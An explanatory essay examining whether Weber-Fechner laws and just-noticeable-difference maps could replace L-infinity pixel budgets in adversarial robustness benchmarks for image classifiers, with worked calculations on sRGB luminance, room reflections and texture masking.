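# Can Weber-Fechner and just-noticeable-difference models replace L-infinity balls in robustness tests of vision models?

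## Perturbation budgets and noticing thresholds

An image classifier is a program, now usually a neural network, that assigns an image a label such as "panda" or "stop sign". In the early 2010s, researchers found that a slight, carefully chosen change to the pixels can make an accurate classifier return the wrong label, even though a person still sees the same picture. An image altered this way is called an adversarial example, and a model is robust if such changes don't affect the label it returns. To compare models for robustness, researchers must decide how large a change still counts as slight. Most cap how much any pixel value may change, commonly at 4 or 8 steps ("levels") on the scale from 0 to 255, and many defend the cap by saying that people cannot notice changes that small.

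Ernst Weber and Gustav Fechner founded psychophysics, the study of what people notice, in the nineteenth century. Its basic measure is the just-noticeable difference (JND), the smallest change that an observer detects at a specified rate in a specified task. Under Weber's law, the JND is a constant fraction of the starting intensity. If models of this kind predict well what people notice in images, they could set the limit in robustness tests in place of a uniform cap on pixel changes.

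### How a robustness test works

A robustness test needs labelled images, a classifier, an attack and a perturbation budget. The perturbation, δ, is the list of pixel-by-pixel differences between the changed image and its original, and the budget defines which perturbations the attacker may use. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020), the paper behind a standard public ranking of robust models, counts a perturbation as successful if it lies within the budget and the classifier no longer gives the correct label. Robust accuracy is the share of test images on which no perturbation in the budget succeeds.

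Computing that share exactly is intractable for any network of useful size, so testers run attacks instead. A typical attack computes how the classifier's error changes with each pixel value, moves every value slightly in the direction that increases the error, brings any value that has left the budget back within it, and repeats. An image counts as robust if every attack fails on it, so weak attacks overstate robustness, and the published figure is only an upper bound on the true one. To tighten the bound, RobustBench uses AutoAttack, which runs four attacks in sequence, each on the images that the earlier attacks failed on.

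Adversarial robustness tests are meant to find the worst case. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a system that fails one time in a billion. A million random trials have just under a 0.1% chance of exposing the failure, whereas an adversary searches for it.

The usual budget is the L-infinity ball. For an image with n pixel values (a colour image has three per pixel) it admits every perturbation for which

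‖δ‖∞ = max(|δ₁|, |δ₂|, …, |δₙ|) ≤ ε

where ε, epsilon, is the size of the ball in levels. Take an image of three grey pixels with values 10, 120 and 250, and let ε be 8. The first pixel may then take any value from 2 to 18, the second from 112 to 128, and the third from 242 to 255, where the scale ends. That makes 17 × 17 × 14 = 4,046 permitted images. The perturbation (8, −8, 5) is inside the ball. The perturbation (0, 9, 0) is outside, although it touches one pixel and changes far less in total.

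Suppose a toy classifier adds the first and third values, subtracts twice the second, and answers "A" if the result is positive. The original scores 10 − 240 + 250 = 20, so the answer is "A". With ε at 8, the worst perturbation is (−8, 8, −8), which lowers the score by 32 and flips the answer. With ε at 4, the worst perturbation lowers it by only 16, and the answer stays "A". The attack changes every pixel by the full ε, in whichever direction lowers the score. Small changes add up the same way in a real photograph, and a colour image of 299 × 299 pixels has 268,203 values that can be changed. The cap is the same for the dark pixel at 10 as for the bright one at 250, whatever surrounds them.

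RobustBench sets ε at 8 pixel-intensity levels for CIFAR-10, a set of 32 × 32 thumbnails in ten classes, and at 4 for ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) reports that the 98 ranked CIFAR-10 models average 53.44% robust accuracy at 8 levels. The best reaches 75.28%, compared with 93.6% on unaltered images. The 30 ImageNet models average 46.69% at 4 levels.

### Three jobs for one limit

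A perturbation budget may be meant to keep an inspector from noticing the change, to preserve the image's true label, or to test all models on one fixed set of allowed changes that attacks can search easily.

Perturbation budgets were originally meant to keep attacks concealed. Sen, Zhu and colleagues (2019), in *Should Adversarial Attacks Use Pixel p-Norm?*, point out that this motive assumes an "inspector" who screens suspicious items before they reach the classifier. If the inspector is a person, the right limit is a noticing threshold. But attackers may not face such a person. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, looked for a real product or service where an attack would have to be indistinguishable from the original, and found no compelling case. For example, someone who streams a pay-per-view boxing match past a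 copyright filter can crop the picture or film it off a television, because viewers will tolerate the changes. Gilmer and colleagues acknowledge that a less noticeable attack may last longer or be easier to deny. The inspector may also be a program. *Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?* (2021) reports that even simple detectors catch nearly all AutoAttack images at 8 levels, and a human JND does not predict what such a detector catches.

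Preserving the label is a looser requirement than hiding the change, since a person can see grain all over a photograph of a cat and still call it a cat. It is also the stated reason for the limits in RobustBench, where Croce and colleagues used ε values from the literature that should leave the true label unchanged. For CIFAR-10, *Scaling Adversarial Training to Large Perturbation Bounds* (2022) describes images perturbed by 8 levels as similar to their originals. At 16 levels some look partly modified, and at 32 the changes are obvious and in many cases alter the label a person would give. A limit meant to protect the label could therefore be much higher than one meant to hide the change.

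A fixed test can be justified without appealing to perception. Carlini and colleagues call the norm-based budget "highly limited" as a picture of real threats, but they keep it because it is well defined, and a robustness claim can be refuted only if it states which changes it covers. They also expect a model that fails inside the ball to fail against less constrained attackers. Mangal, Leino and colleagues (2023), in *Is Certifying $\ell_p$ Robustness Still Worthwhile?*, add that nobody can write down the general similarity of two images in a form that supports a proof. Using a second neural network to judge similarity does not help, because an adversary may fool both networks at once. That objection applies more strongly to distances learned by networks than to a JND formula, which is at least explicit.

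Even for this job, a single ε is limiting because model rankings can change with its value. When Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026) varied ε in *Adversarial Frontiers*, all ten of their ImageNet models moved at least two places in the ranking under L-infinity attacks. They recommend ranking models by the whole curve of robust accuracy against ε.

Some authors now state what their perturbation budget is meant to do. *Vision-Language Model Confidence Is Not a Property of the Answer* (2026) uses 8 levels for its main results and describes the change as small but "not strictly imperceptible". It also reports LPIPS, a distance computed from a neural network's internal activations. LPIPS averaged 0.067 for the attacked images, compared with 0.006 for a near-lossless JPEG copy and 0.074 for a two-pixel crop and resize.

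Earlier papers justified their choice of norm less carefully. *Popular Imperceptibility Measures in Visual Adversarial Attacks are Far from Human Perception* (Sen, Zhu and colleagues, 2020) surveyed 32 papers and found that 27 of them, each with over 100 citations, measured the size of a change by a pixel norm (the L-infinity norm or one of its relatives). Of the 27, 20% assumed without evidence that the norm matches human perception, 50% used it because other papers did, and the rest gave no justification. Evidence about human perception is unnecessary when the norm serves only as a fixed test, but the papers that assumed a match needed it and, by this count, gave none.

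### How experimenters measure noticing

To find a threshold, an experimenter shows an observer the same kind of change at several strengths, many times each, and records how often the observer detects it. The rate climbs along an S-shaped curve, the psychometric function. *Learning to Observe* (2019), which deals with distorted images, gives it as

Ψ(x) = γ + (1 − γ) f(x; α, β)

Here x is the strength of the change and γ is the success rate of pure guessing. The function f rises from 0 to 1; α sets where it rises and β sets how steeply. The threshold is the strength at which the curve reaches a success rate the experimenter has chosen.

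The JND depends heavily on the detection rate used to define it. Suppose a hypothetical observer notices a change of x levels with probability f(x) = 1 − exp(−(x/α)^β), where α = 6 levels and β = 2. This observer sees a change of 2 levels on about one trial in ten, 4 levels on 36% of trials, 8 levels on 83% and 12 levels on 98%. The JND is 5.0 levels at a 50% detection rate and 9.1 levels at a 90% rate, so a budget of 8 levels is above the first and below the second. *A Survey of Perception-Based Visualization Studies by Task* (2021) gives 50% as the usual rate and notes that others are used.

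The measured threshold also depends on the task. In a yes/no task, the observer reports whether a change is there. In a forced-choice task, the observer picks which of two presentations contains it, so blind guessing is right 50% of the time. *Developing Bayesian adaptive methods for estimating sensitivity thresholds (d′)* gives 50% "yes" and 75% correct as typical threshold points for the two tasks. These are consistent, because someone who sees the change on half the trials and guesses on the rest will be right 75% of the time. Forced choice is slow. *Assessing invariance to affine transformations in image quality metrics* (2024) needed 1,500 choices for one curve, with 5 observers each judging 20 strengths of change 15 times.

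In a same-different task, the observer sees two stimuli and answers "same" or "different". *Revisiting Channel Effectiveness* (2026) used this task to find JNDs for the visual elements of charts, with pairs that differed by at most 10%. Participants understand the task immediately, as *Deciphering human decision rules in motion discrimination* notes, but the sensitivity inferred from their answers depends on the decision rule they are assumed to have followed.

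Some participants also answer "different" when the two stimuli are identical. Ignoring these false alarms can greatly overstate how often people detect a difference. In *Near-Merger and Contextual Sensitivity in the Perception of /n-l/ in Sichuan Mandarin*, a study of speech sounds, listeners in one condition answered "different" to 36.5% of the differing pairs, but also to 22% of the identical pairs. In the simple correction for detection tasks given in *Visual processing*, the hit rate equals s + f(1 − s), where s is the share of trials on which the observer perceives something and f is now the false-alarm rate. Applied to the speech figures, this correction gives s = (0.365 − 0.22)/(1 − 0.22), or about 19%, roughly half the uncorrected rate. The speech study itself fitted a more elaborate model.

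False alarms show how readily a person reports a change, which is separate from how well that person sees. Yes/no thresholds mix the two and are generally higher, according to *Are you sure?*, because observers don't have to guess. Forced choice reduces the problem but needs roughly twice as many trials.

The adjustment task is the quickest. The observer controls the strength of the change and stops where it becomes just noticeable, as the participants of Sen and colleagues did with the arrow keys, so each trial yields a threshold directly. But the observer decides what "just noticeable" means, and the experimenter cannot count false alarms because the task has no identical pairs. The observer also knows that a change is coming and can go back to the original, which a real inspector may never have seen. According to Gilmer and colleagues, viewing time and motivation also shift the result.

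Using a norm ball as a perturbation budget assumes a sharp threshold for noticing changes. As Sen and colleagues describe it, every image has a radius below which an ideal observer, representing the median person, sees no difference, and at or above which that observer sees one. A psychometric function has no such threshold. Experimenters set one by choosing a detection rate, a task and a group of observers, so a budget based on the resulting JND depends on all three choices.

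### Necessary limits and sufficient limits

If those choices are settled, every changed image either counts as similar to its original or does not. *On the Suitability of Lp-norms for Creating and Preventing Adversarial Examples* (Sharif, Bauer and Reiter, 2018) distinguishes two properties that a limit may have. A limit is necessary for similarity if every similar image lies within it, and sufficient if every image within it is similar.

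If a limit is not necessary for stealth, some images outside it still look unaltered. Attacks that stay within the limit never produce those images, and a defence trained on it can remain vulnerable to them. Small rotations and shifts are the standard counterexample to the L-infinity ball. Sharif and colleagues show two thumbnails altered in this way that look much like their originals, although at least 3,010 of the 3,072 pixel values in each have changed and the largest change is at least 0.87 of the full scale, or about 222 levels.

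If a limit is not sufficient to keep a changed image looking like the original, an attacker who relies on it may produce changes that people notice, and a defender may train a classifier to keep the original label when people would choose another. In user studies, Sharif and colleagues found images within commonly used limits that people labelled differently from the originals. They note that the adversarial examples in earlier papers may still have been imperceptible, because a particular attack produces only some of the images the limit permits.

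Raising ε takes in more of the similar images but also more of the dissimilar ones. Staying within the limit is trivially sufficient for similarity at ε = 0 and trivially necessary at ε = 255. A single ε can be both sufficient and necessary only if the unnoticed changes form a cube with equal sides. The user study by Sen and colleagues suggests that they do not, since people noticed one perturbation at 4 levels and another only at 35. Any ε of 4 or more admits changes that those participants could see, and any ε below 34 excludes changes that they could not. The simplest fix is to set a separate cap for each pixel, so that the sides can differ, and Weber's law is the oldest rule for setting those caps.

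## What Weber's and Fechner's laws predict for a fixed pixel limit

Weber's law relates a just-noticeable change to the intensity it starts from. For a patch of a screen, the intensity I is the amount of light that the patch sends to the viewer. If ΔI is the smallest change in that light that an observer notices, then

ΔI / I = k

The constant k is the Weber fraction. If k is 2%, an observer notices a change of 2 units of light on a patch of 100 units, but needs a change of 20 on a patch of 1,000. A limit based on the law would therefore let an attacker change the light of a bright patch more than that of a dark one. The L-infinity ball sets the same maximum change in pixel value for every pixel. Pixel values are not proportional to light, so comparing the two limits requires converting one to the other, and the result depends on the screen and the room's lighting as well as on k.

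### From noticeable steps to a scale of sensation

Weber reported in 1834 that how well people can tell two stimuli apart depends on the ratio of their intensities, and Fechner later put the finding into mathematical form. Algom, in *The Weber–Fechner Law*, points out that every term in the formula is physical. The observer only judges whether two stimuli differ. The law therefore gives the size of a just-noticeable difference in units of light, but not how large that difference feels.

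Fechner wanted a scale for the feeling itself. The usual derivation of his law adds one assumption to Weber's: every JND is an equal step of sensation. Call the sensation S. Each JND adds the same amount to S and is a fixed fraction of I, so a small increase dI adds

dS = c · dI / I

where c depends only on the units. Adding up these small steps from I₀, the weakest intensity that produces any sensation, gives Fechner's law:

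S = c · ln(I / I₀)

Equal ratios of light thus produce equal steps of sensation. Fechner, in *Elements of Psychophysics*, illustrated this with a table of logarithms, in which going from 10 to 11 adds exactly as much as going from 100 to 110. The same reasoning gives the number of JNDs between two intensities. Each JND multiplies the light by 1 + k, so

number of JNDs = ln(I₂ / I₁) / ln(1 + k)

With k at 2%, doubling the light always takes 35 JNDs, whether it goes from 1 unit to 2 or from 100 to 200.

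Fechner may not have reasoned this way. Dzhafarov and Colonius (2011) argue in *The Fechnerian Idea* that he derived his law in two valid ways, neither of which uses JNDs. Both start from the principle that the ratio of two stimuli determines how different they seem. In *My own viewpoint on mental measurement* (1887), his last reply to critics, Fechner held that any steps people judge equal may be added up, and that Weber's law is not a precondition. However Fechner reasoned, Weber's law could be true and his own false, because Weber's law doesn't require JNDs to feel equal.

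The best-known evidence that JNDs are not equal steps in sensation came from the psychologist S. S. Stevens in the 1950s. Stevens asked people to rate intensities with numbers and found that the ratings followed a power of the intensity instead of its logarithm. For the brightness of a small target, the exponent was about 0.33. On that scale, a patch with 1,000 times as much light as another gets a rating about ten times as high. One JND also adds about ten times as much to the brighter patch's rating as to the dimmer patch's.

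Zhou, Duong and Simoncelli (2024), in *A unified framework for perceived magnitude and discriminability of sensory stimuli*, reconcile the two results by separating the average response inside the observer from its noise. The same stimulus produces a slightly different response each time, and an observer detects a change when the average response shifts by enough to stand out from that variation. If μ(I) is the average response and σ(I) the size of the noise, sensitivity is

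D(I) = |μ′(I)| / σ(I)

where μ′ is the slope of μ, and the JND is inversely proportional to D. Weber's law holds whenever D is proportional to 1/I. A logarithmic response with constant noise satisfies this, as Fechner's account would have it. But so does a response that rises in direct proportion to the light, provided the noise rises in proportion too. Threshold measurements alone cannot tell these cases apart.

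If ratings reflect the average response μ, Stevens's power law makes μ proportional to I^α. The slope of μ is then proportional to I^(α−1), so Weber's law requires noise proportional to I^α, and therefore to μ itself. Both laws can then hold for any exponent. Zhou and colleagues tested a more general version on published data for sweetness, saltiness, two kinds of sound and visual contrast. They fitted a curve to the thresholds, combined it with a model of noise in nerve cells, and matched the average ratings well in all five cases. Each match used three adjustable constants, so it is weaker evidence than a prediction fixed in advance, and none of the data sets concerned the brightness of a plain patch. Researchers were still studying the response curve and noise behind perceived contrast in 2025 (Rodríguez-Arribas, López-Moliner and Linares, *Characterizing the internal representation of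 contrast through magnitude estimation*).

The dispute over Fechner's assumption affects only some perturbation budgets. A limit of one JND needs only Weber's law. A tester relies on Fechner's assumption when setting the limit at several JNDs, or when treating a change of 20 JNDs as five times as visible as a change of 4. Even then the assumption may be adequate, because someone checking an altered image against its original is comparing two stimuli. Zhou and colleagues note that such comparisons do seem to follow summed JNDs when the stimuli are clearly different, although absolute ratings do not.

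### Where Weber's law breaks down

Weber's law cannot be right for very faint light. It predicts a JND of zero at I = 0, so an observer in total darkness would notice any light, however faint. The threshold instead stops falling, partly because nerve cells stay active without any stimulus and a faint signal has to stand out from that activity. Fechner knew that the law had limits and compared it to Kepler's laws of planetary motion, which astronomers use despite small deviations.

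In dim light, the arrival of the light itself is irregular. Light comes in photons, and their number fluctuates by roughly the square root of its average. A receptor that catches 100 photons on average will vary by about 10, or 10%. One that catches 10,000 will vary by about 100, or 1%. If this variation sets the threshold, ΔI grows with the square root of I and the Weber fraction rises as the light falls. Vision scientists call this the de Vries–Rose law. A formula from the psychologist J. P. Guilford covers both cases:

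ΔI = k · I^g

This is Weber's law when g is 1 and the square-root law when g is 0.5. According to Algom, experiments across the senses typically give values of g between these two. Some also show deviations at high intensities.

DICOM's *Grayscale Standard Display Function* (2024), a standard for displaying medical images, can be used to calculate the size of the effect on a screen. It lists 1,023 luminance levels, each one JND above the last, from 0.05 to 4,000 candelas per square metre (cd/m², the unit for light coming off a surface). The levels come from Peter Barten's model of human vision, and the JNDs are all for the same test pattern, a small square of soft-edged stripes. In the standard's formula, one JND is about 9% of the luminance at 0.05 cd/m², 2.4% at 1, 1.1% at 10, 0.75% at 100 and 0.66% at 1,000. Under Weber's law, all five percentages would be equal. The law is a fair approximation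 above 100 cd/m² and a poor one below 10.

The reference screen for ordinary web images displays white at only 80 cd/m², so the dark half of a photograph falls in the range where Weber's law fits poorly. The calculations below use 2% as an illustrative round figure. It is close to the standard's value for darker greys but too high for lighter ones.

### Pixel values are not light

Nearly all images on the web use an encoding called sRGB, which Hewlett-Packard and Microsoft proposed in 1996. To recover the light from a pixel value V between 0 and 255, first set c = V/255. The light, as a share of white, is then

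I = c / 12.92, if c ≤ 0.04045
I = ((c + 0.055) / 1.055)^2.4, if c is larger

W3C's *MathML version of the relative luminance definition* gives the formula in this form. The first line applies only to levels 0 to 10. A pixel at level 128, halfway up the scale, gives off 21.6% as much light as a white one.

The curve suited the cathode-ray tubes of the time, and it also suits human vision. In *A Standard Default Color Space for the Internet*, Stokes, Anderson and colleagues (1996) report that equal steps in the encoded values look nearly equal. They note that if the values were proportional to light, a middle grey would sit at level 46. Everything darker would share the 46 levels below it, and smooth shadows would break into visible bands.

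The encoding therefore already contains part of Weber's law. Above level 10, the formula amounts to raising V + 14 to the power 2.4, so a small change of Δ levels changes the light by a fraction of about

2.4 · Δ / (V + 14)

This fraction falls as V rises, but much less steeply than it would if pixel values were proportional to light. If sRGB followed Weber's law exactly, the fraction would be the same at every V. Raising a patch by 8 levels adds 0.7% of white's light at level 32 and 6.2% at level 224, about nine times as much. But the patch at 224 gives off 52 times as much light, so Weber's law would require an increase in light 52 times as large.

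Applying the law without converting pixel values to physical intensity sets the limit incorrectly. *GreedyFool* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020), for example, states the law for physical intensity but bases its measure of visibility directly on pixel values.

### Eight levels on three grey patches

Adding 8 levels to every pixel, which is within the budget that RobustBench uses for CIFAR-10, brightens a dark grey patch proportionally more than a light one. The luminance of a uniform patch at level 32 rises from 1.44% of white to 2.12%, an increase of 47%. A patch at level 128 goes from 21.6% to 24.6%, an increase of 14%, and one at level 224 goes from 74.5% to 80.7%, an increase of 8%.

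With a Weber fraction of 2%, the dark patch has changed by ln(1.47)/ln(1.02), or about 19 JNDs. (Dividing 47% by 2% gives about 23, which is too high because each JND is 2% of the light level reached after the previous one.) The middle patch has changed by about 7 JNDs and the bright one by about 4. The same 8-level change is therefore nearly five times as many JNDs on the dark patch as on the bright one, and it is more than one JND on all three.

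These figures unrealistically assume a perfectly dark room and a screen whose black gives off no light. The International Color Consortium's *sRGB* entry lists a black level of 0.2 cd/m² for the reference screen, which is 0.25% of white. Adding that light to the dark patch reduces its 19 JNDs to 17.

Light from the room has a larger effect. A screen reflects some of it to the viewer, who sees the sum of the two. If the reflected light is r, the ratio that matters becomes

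(I₂ + r) / (I₁ + r)

In their sRGB proposal, Stokes and colleagues set the reflected light at 1% of white for the dim room they recommend and at 5% for a typical office. With 1%, the dark patch goes from 2.44% of white to 3.12%, a rise of 28% (about 12 JNDs) instead of 47%. With 5%, the rise is 11%, or about 5 JNDs. The percentage rise for the bright patch hardly changes, because the reflection is small compared with the patch's own light.

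The table gives the results for all three patches, along with those from the medical display formula, which accounts for the eye's lower contrast sensitivity in dim light. The formula's columns assume a white of 80 cd/m².

| Change in level | Rise in the screen's own light | JNDs at k = 2%, no reflected light | Same, 1% reflected | Same, 5% reflected | JNDs by the DICOM formula, no reflected light | Same, 1% reflected | Same, 5% reflected |
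|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 to 40 | 47% | 19 | 12 | 5 | 18 | 13 | 7 |
| 128 to 136 | 14% | 7 | 6 | 5 | 13 | 13 | 11 |
| 224 to 232 | 8% | 4 | 4 | 4 | 10 | 10 | 9 |

In a dark room, both methods predict that the change is easiest to see on the dark patch. In an office, Weber's law predicts that it is about equally visible on all three patches, while the DICOM formula predicts that it is hardest to see on the dark one. So whether a limit should rise or fall with brightness depends on the room. The DICOM figures are for stripes and apply only roughly to plain patches, but the reversal has a simple cause. Reflected light makes small differences harder to see in dark areas, where the eye is already less sensitive.

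Pure black shows this most clearly. Raising it from level 0 to level 8 adds 0.24% of white's luminance. Under Weber's law, that change equals infinitely many JNDs with no other light, 11 with reflected light at 1% of white's luminance, and between 2 and 3 with reflected light at 5%.

A benchmark that used these laws would have to specify a screen and room lighting, both of which vary widely in practice. Stokes and colleagues mention older monitors that reflected up to 20% of the light falling on them, and users who change the brightness setting during the day. A tester who ignores this will tend to overestimate how visible changes are in the dark parts of an image.

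### A limit that varies with brightness

Weber's law can be turned into a cap for each pixel by asking how many levels make up one JND. With no reflected light and k at 2%, the answer above level 10 is close to

cap = (V + 14) / 120

which gives 0.4 levels at V = 32, 1.2 at 128 and 2.0 at 224. With 5% reflected light the caps are 1.7, 1.4 and 2.1 levels, and black gets 3.3.

An attack is as easy to run within the resulting budget as within the L-infinity ball. The only change is that it brings each value back within that pixel's own range. In the office setting, the caps for the three grey pixels at 10, 120 and 250 round down to 3, 1 and 2 levels. The attacker may therefore use 7 × 3 × 5 = 105 images, compared with 4,046 when ε is 8. The toy classifier's score can now fall by only 7, from 20 to 13, so the answer stays "A".

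Outside the deep shadows, the office caps all lie between about 1.3 and 2.4 levels. So for uniform patches in an ordinary room, Weber's law supports nearly the same cap for every pixel, because sRGB and the reflected light even out most of the differences. The main departure from current practice is that the cap is smaller. For 8 levels to be just noticeable on the three grey patches in the office, the Weber fraction would have to be between about 8% and 11%, but the DICOM formula gives a fraction below 2% at those patches' light levels.

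Changes are harder to see in photographs than in plain patches. Brightness alone cannot explain why the thresholds in the user study by Sen and colleagues differed so widely between perturbations. Weber's law describes one patch of uniform intensity and has no term for what surrounds a pixel. It therefore gives grass and clear sky the same limit on pixel changes if they are equally bright, even though the texture of grass hides changes.

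Weber's law also has no term for how fine a pattern is. Suppose an attacker adds 8 levels to every second pixel of the patch at level 128 and subtracts 8 from the others, like a chessboard. Each increase is about 7 JNDs for the individual pixel, the same as when the whole patch gets brighter. From far enough away, the squares blur together, and the average light of the patch has risen by only 0.5%, about a quarter of a JND. Weber's law gives either answer, depending on whether the stimulus is the pixel or the blurred patch, and doesn't specify which to use. The medical standard, DICOM, has the same limitation. According to its text, its steps are equally visible only for the test pattern, shown at one brightness at a time, and in general not for an image that mixes brightnesses and patterns.

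Weber's law for luminance ignores changes in colour. The sRGB definition of luminance gives green light a weight of 71.5%, red 21.3% and blue 7.2%. On the same grey patch at level 128, an attacker can raise red by 8 levels, lower green by 3 and raise blue by 5. The total luminance changes by less than 0.05%, so the law predicts that nobody will notice, even though the patch turns slightly pink.

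## Models that add texture, pattern size and pooling

Engineers who compress or watermark images need to know how much each pixel can change before viewers notice. Many use a JND map, which gives a threshold in levels for every pixel of a particular image and accounts for the texture around it. The simplest kind works directly on pixel values. According to *Towards Top-Down Just Noticeable Difference Estimation of Natural Images* (2021), it began with a model that combined the effects of the brightness of a pixel's surroundings and the contrast within them. Later researchers refined both.

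Such a map still doesn't account for how fine a pattern of changes is, or for the way many small changes can add up to a visible one. Models calibrated on measurements of human vision include both, but they require the screen's properties and the viewing distance as inputs.

### A threshold for every pixel

On a plain background the threshold depends on brightness alone, an effect called luminance adaptation, LA. If B is the average pixel value around a pixel, *Watermark Anything with Localized Messages* (2024) gives

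LA = 17 · (1 − √(B/127)) + 3, if B ≤ 127
LA = 3 · (B − 127) / 128 + 3, if B > 127

This gives a threshold of 20 levels on black, 3 on mid-grey and 6 on white. *A Survey of Visual Just Noticeable Difference Estimation* (Wu, Shi and Lin, 2019), *Perception Improvement for Free* (Wang, Feng and colleagues, 2020) and *Active Image Indexing* (2022) omit the final "+ 3" from the first line. Without it, the threshold is 17 levels on black, falls almost to zero at level 126 and jumps to 3 at level 127. The omission is probably a misprint, since adding the 3 makes the two halves of the formula meet.

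Texture masking, TM, is the threshold that the surrounding texture produces. Wu and colleagues estimate it from local contrast. Four filters, one for each direction, compare the pixel values on one side of a pixel with those on the other, and the largest difference is the luminance contrast, LC. A straight line fitted to thresholds from a viewing test gives

TM = 0.115 · LC

so a light-dark difference of 100 levels hides a change of 11.5. This rule overestimates thresholds along edges. Wang and colleagues therefore use a variant that multiplies the largest filter response by a blurred map of the image's edges.

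The map combines the two effects:

J = TM + LA − C · min(TM, LA)

The subtraction allows for the overlap between the two thresholds. When C is 0 the thresholds add up, and when C is 1 only the larger one counts. The earliest model used the larger one, as does *AdvJND* (Zhang, Qiao and colleagues, 2020). Wang and colleagues set C at 0.3.

A pixel in a smooth mid-grey sky, with a TM of 0 and an LA of 3, has a threshold of J = 0 + 3 − 0 = 3 levels. For a pixel in equally bright grass with a TM of 12, J = 12 + 3 − 0.3 · 3 = 14.1 levels. An L-infinity ball with ε = 8 therefore allows changes of up to 2.7 thresholds in the sky but only 0.6 of a threshold in the grass.

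The grass in this example has strong contrast. By the straight-line rule, a TM of 12 requires a local difference of 104 levels, as between sunlit blades and deep shadow. If the difference were 40 levels, TM would be 4.6 and J would be 6.7, so a change of 8 levels would exceed the threshold in the grass too.

Published versions of the texture term differ widely. To slow its growth at strong edges, Wu and colleagues replace the line with a curve:

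TM = 0.115 · 16 · LC^2.4 / (LC² + 26²)

*Watermark Anything* prints this curve without the factor 0.115. For a contrast value of 100, the survey's version gives 10.9 levels and the watermarking paper's version gives 94.6. A benchmark would have to specify the exact formula, because "a JND map" could refer to either version.

Contrast is also an incomplete measure of texture. Wu and colleagues compare regular slanted bars with random noise of lower contrast. The formulas predict that the bars hide more, but the noise does. Wu and colleagues attribute this to the visual system's ability to predict regular patterns easily. Their model adds a term for how irregular the surrounding 21 × 21 pixels are.

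### Why the map and Weber's law disagree about shadows

On a dark grey patch at level 32, the map's threshold is 11.5 levels, whereas the Weber calculation gave 0.4 in a dark room and 1.7 in an office. At level 128 the results are much closer, with 3.0 levels from the map and 1.2 (dark room) and 1.4 (office) from the Weber calculation. Adding 8 levels to the dark patch is a change of about 19 JNDs by Weber's law in a dark room, but 0.7 of a threshold by the map.

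One reason is that the map never converts pixel values to light. It calculates thresholds in pixel levels directly from pixel values, so they depend on the screen the original observers used. *Watermark Anything* bases its map on a model that Chou and Li published in 1995, a year before the sRGB proposal. If the lowest levels on the observers' screen gave off almost no light, the observers would have needed a change of many levels to see a difference.

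Room light reflected off the screen also raises thresholds in dark parts of the image, but it cannot explain the whole gap. Raising black to level 20 on an sRGB screen adds 0.7% of white's luminance. For that change to equal one JND at a Weber fraction of 2%, reflections would have to add 35% of white's luminance, seven times the figure for a typical office.

How observers judged the patches also matters. Wu and colleagues describe a test in which people viewed a black patch with a lighter centre from a distance of four image heights. They saw no difference when the centre was 5 levels lighter, and could hardly see a difference of 15 levels even when they stared. Most people easily saw a difference of 30 levels. The map's 20 levels lie between 15 and 30, but the survey gives no detection rate for 20. A forced-choice task might well have produced a lower threshold.

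Evidence from video compression also counts against such a large allowance. Compression can turn a smooth gradient into visible steps, known as banding. *BBAND Index* (2020), which describes a program for predicting banding, reports that the steps remain visible even in very dark areas, so the program reduces their predicted visibility only at very bright pixels. In smooth areas, an attacker who used the JND map as a budget could make the largest changes in the shadows, where the map's thresholds are least reliable.

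### How watermarking uses JND maps

A digital watermark is information hidden in a file so that people cannot perceive it but software can reliably detect it. News photographs carry watermarks that identify the agency, and film studios use watermarks to trace leaked copies (Fernandez, 2025, *Watermarking across Modalities for Content Tracing and Generative AI*). Research on watermarking has revived in the 2020s, partly because watermarks can help identify AI-generated pictures. Embedding software can use a JND map to put more of the watermark where texture hides it.

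*Active Image Indexing* uses a JND map to alter images slightly so that a search engine can find edited copies later. It shows one photograph altered in two ways. With a fixed limit of 4 levels, the changes are visible in flat regions such as sea and sky. With the map, some pixels change by as much as 23 levels, yet the result is much less noticeable. The root-mean-square change is also larger with the map, at about 4.9 levels against 3.9. Wu and colleagues show a similar pair with equal amounts of noise, about 11.6 levels on average, and describe the noise placed by the map as almost invisible. Each demonstration uses a single image, and the researchers judged the visibility themselves, so the two examples support the map's general pattern more than its exact thresholds.

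The models also differ in how they treat colour. Wang and colleagues apply the same map to red, green and blue. *Watermark Anything* doubles the allowance for blue, and *Active Image Indexing* allows about five times as much change in blue as in green.

A map that works for watermarks may fail as a perturbation budget. A watermark designer has to hide only the patterns the software produces and can check the results by eye, whereas a budget meant to ensure stealth has to keep every perturbation it allows unnoticed. Attack researchers have also scaled or dropped the map's absolute values. Wang and colleagues multiply their thresholds by a factor of at least 1, because informal studies suggested that occasionally exceeding them did little harm. Zhang and colleagues keep only the relative values, because the absolute ones would have made successful attacks difficult.

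### How visibility depends on the fineness of a pattern

Vision scientists measure the fineness of a striped pattern in cycles per degree, the number of light-dark pairs that fit into one degree of the visual field. Contrast sensitivity is one divided by the lowest contrast at which a viewer can see the pattern. For patterns in shades of grey, this sensitivity peaks between 2 and 4 cycles per degree and falls for coarser and finer ones (Hammou, Cai and colleagues, 2025, *Evaluating quality metrics through the lenses of psychophysical measurements of low-level vision*).

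Wu and colleagues give a formula for the threshold T at w cycles per degree that captures the loss of sensitivity to fine patterns:

T(w) = e^(0.18w) / (1.33 + 0.11w)

By this formula, the thresholds at 15 and 30 cycles per degree are 4.3 and 41 times the threshold at 4 cycles per degree.

An attacker could cover a mid-grey patch with stripes one pixel wide, alternately 8 levels lighter and darker than the original. The difference in light between neighbouring stripes would be 27% of the average. Under the medical display standard, the JND for stripes at 4 cycles per degree is about 1% for a patch this bright. If the screen fits 30 pixels into each degree of the viewer's visual field, the attacker's stripes are at 15 cycles per degree, where the threshold is about 4%, so they are plainly visible. At 60 pixels per degree, they are at 30 cycles per degree, where the threshold is about 41%,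 so they should be invisible. These estimates are rough because they combine two formulas from different experiments. Neither an L-infinity ball nor a pixel-based JND map distinguishes between the two cases.

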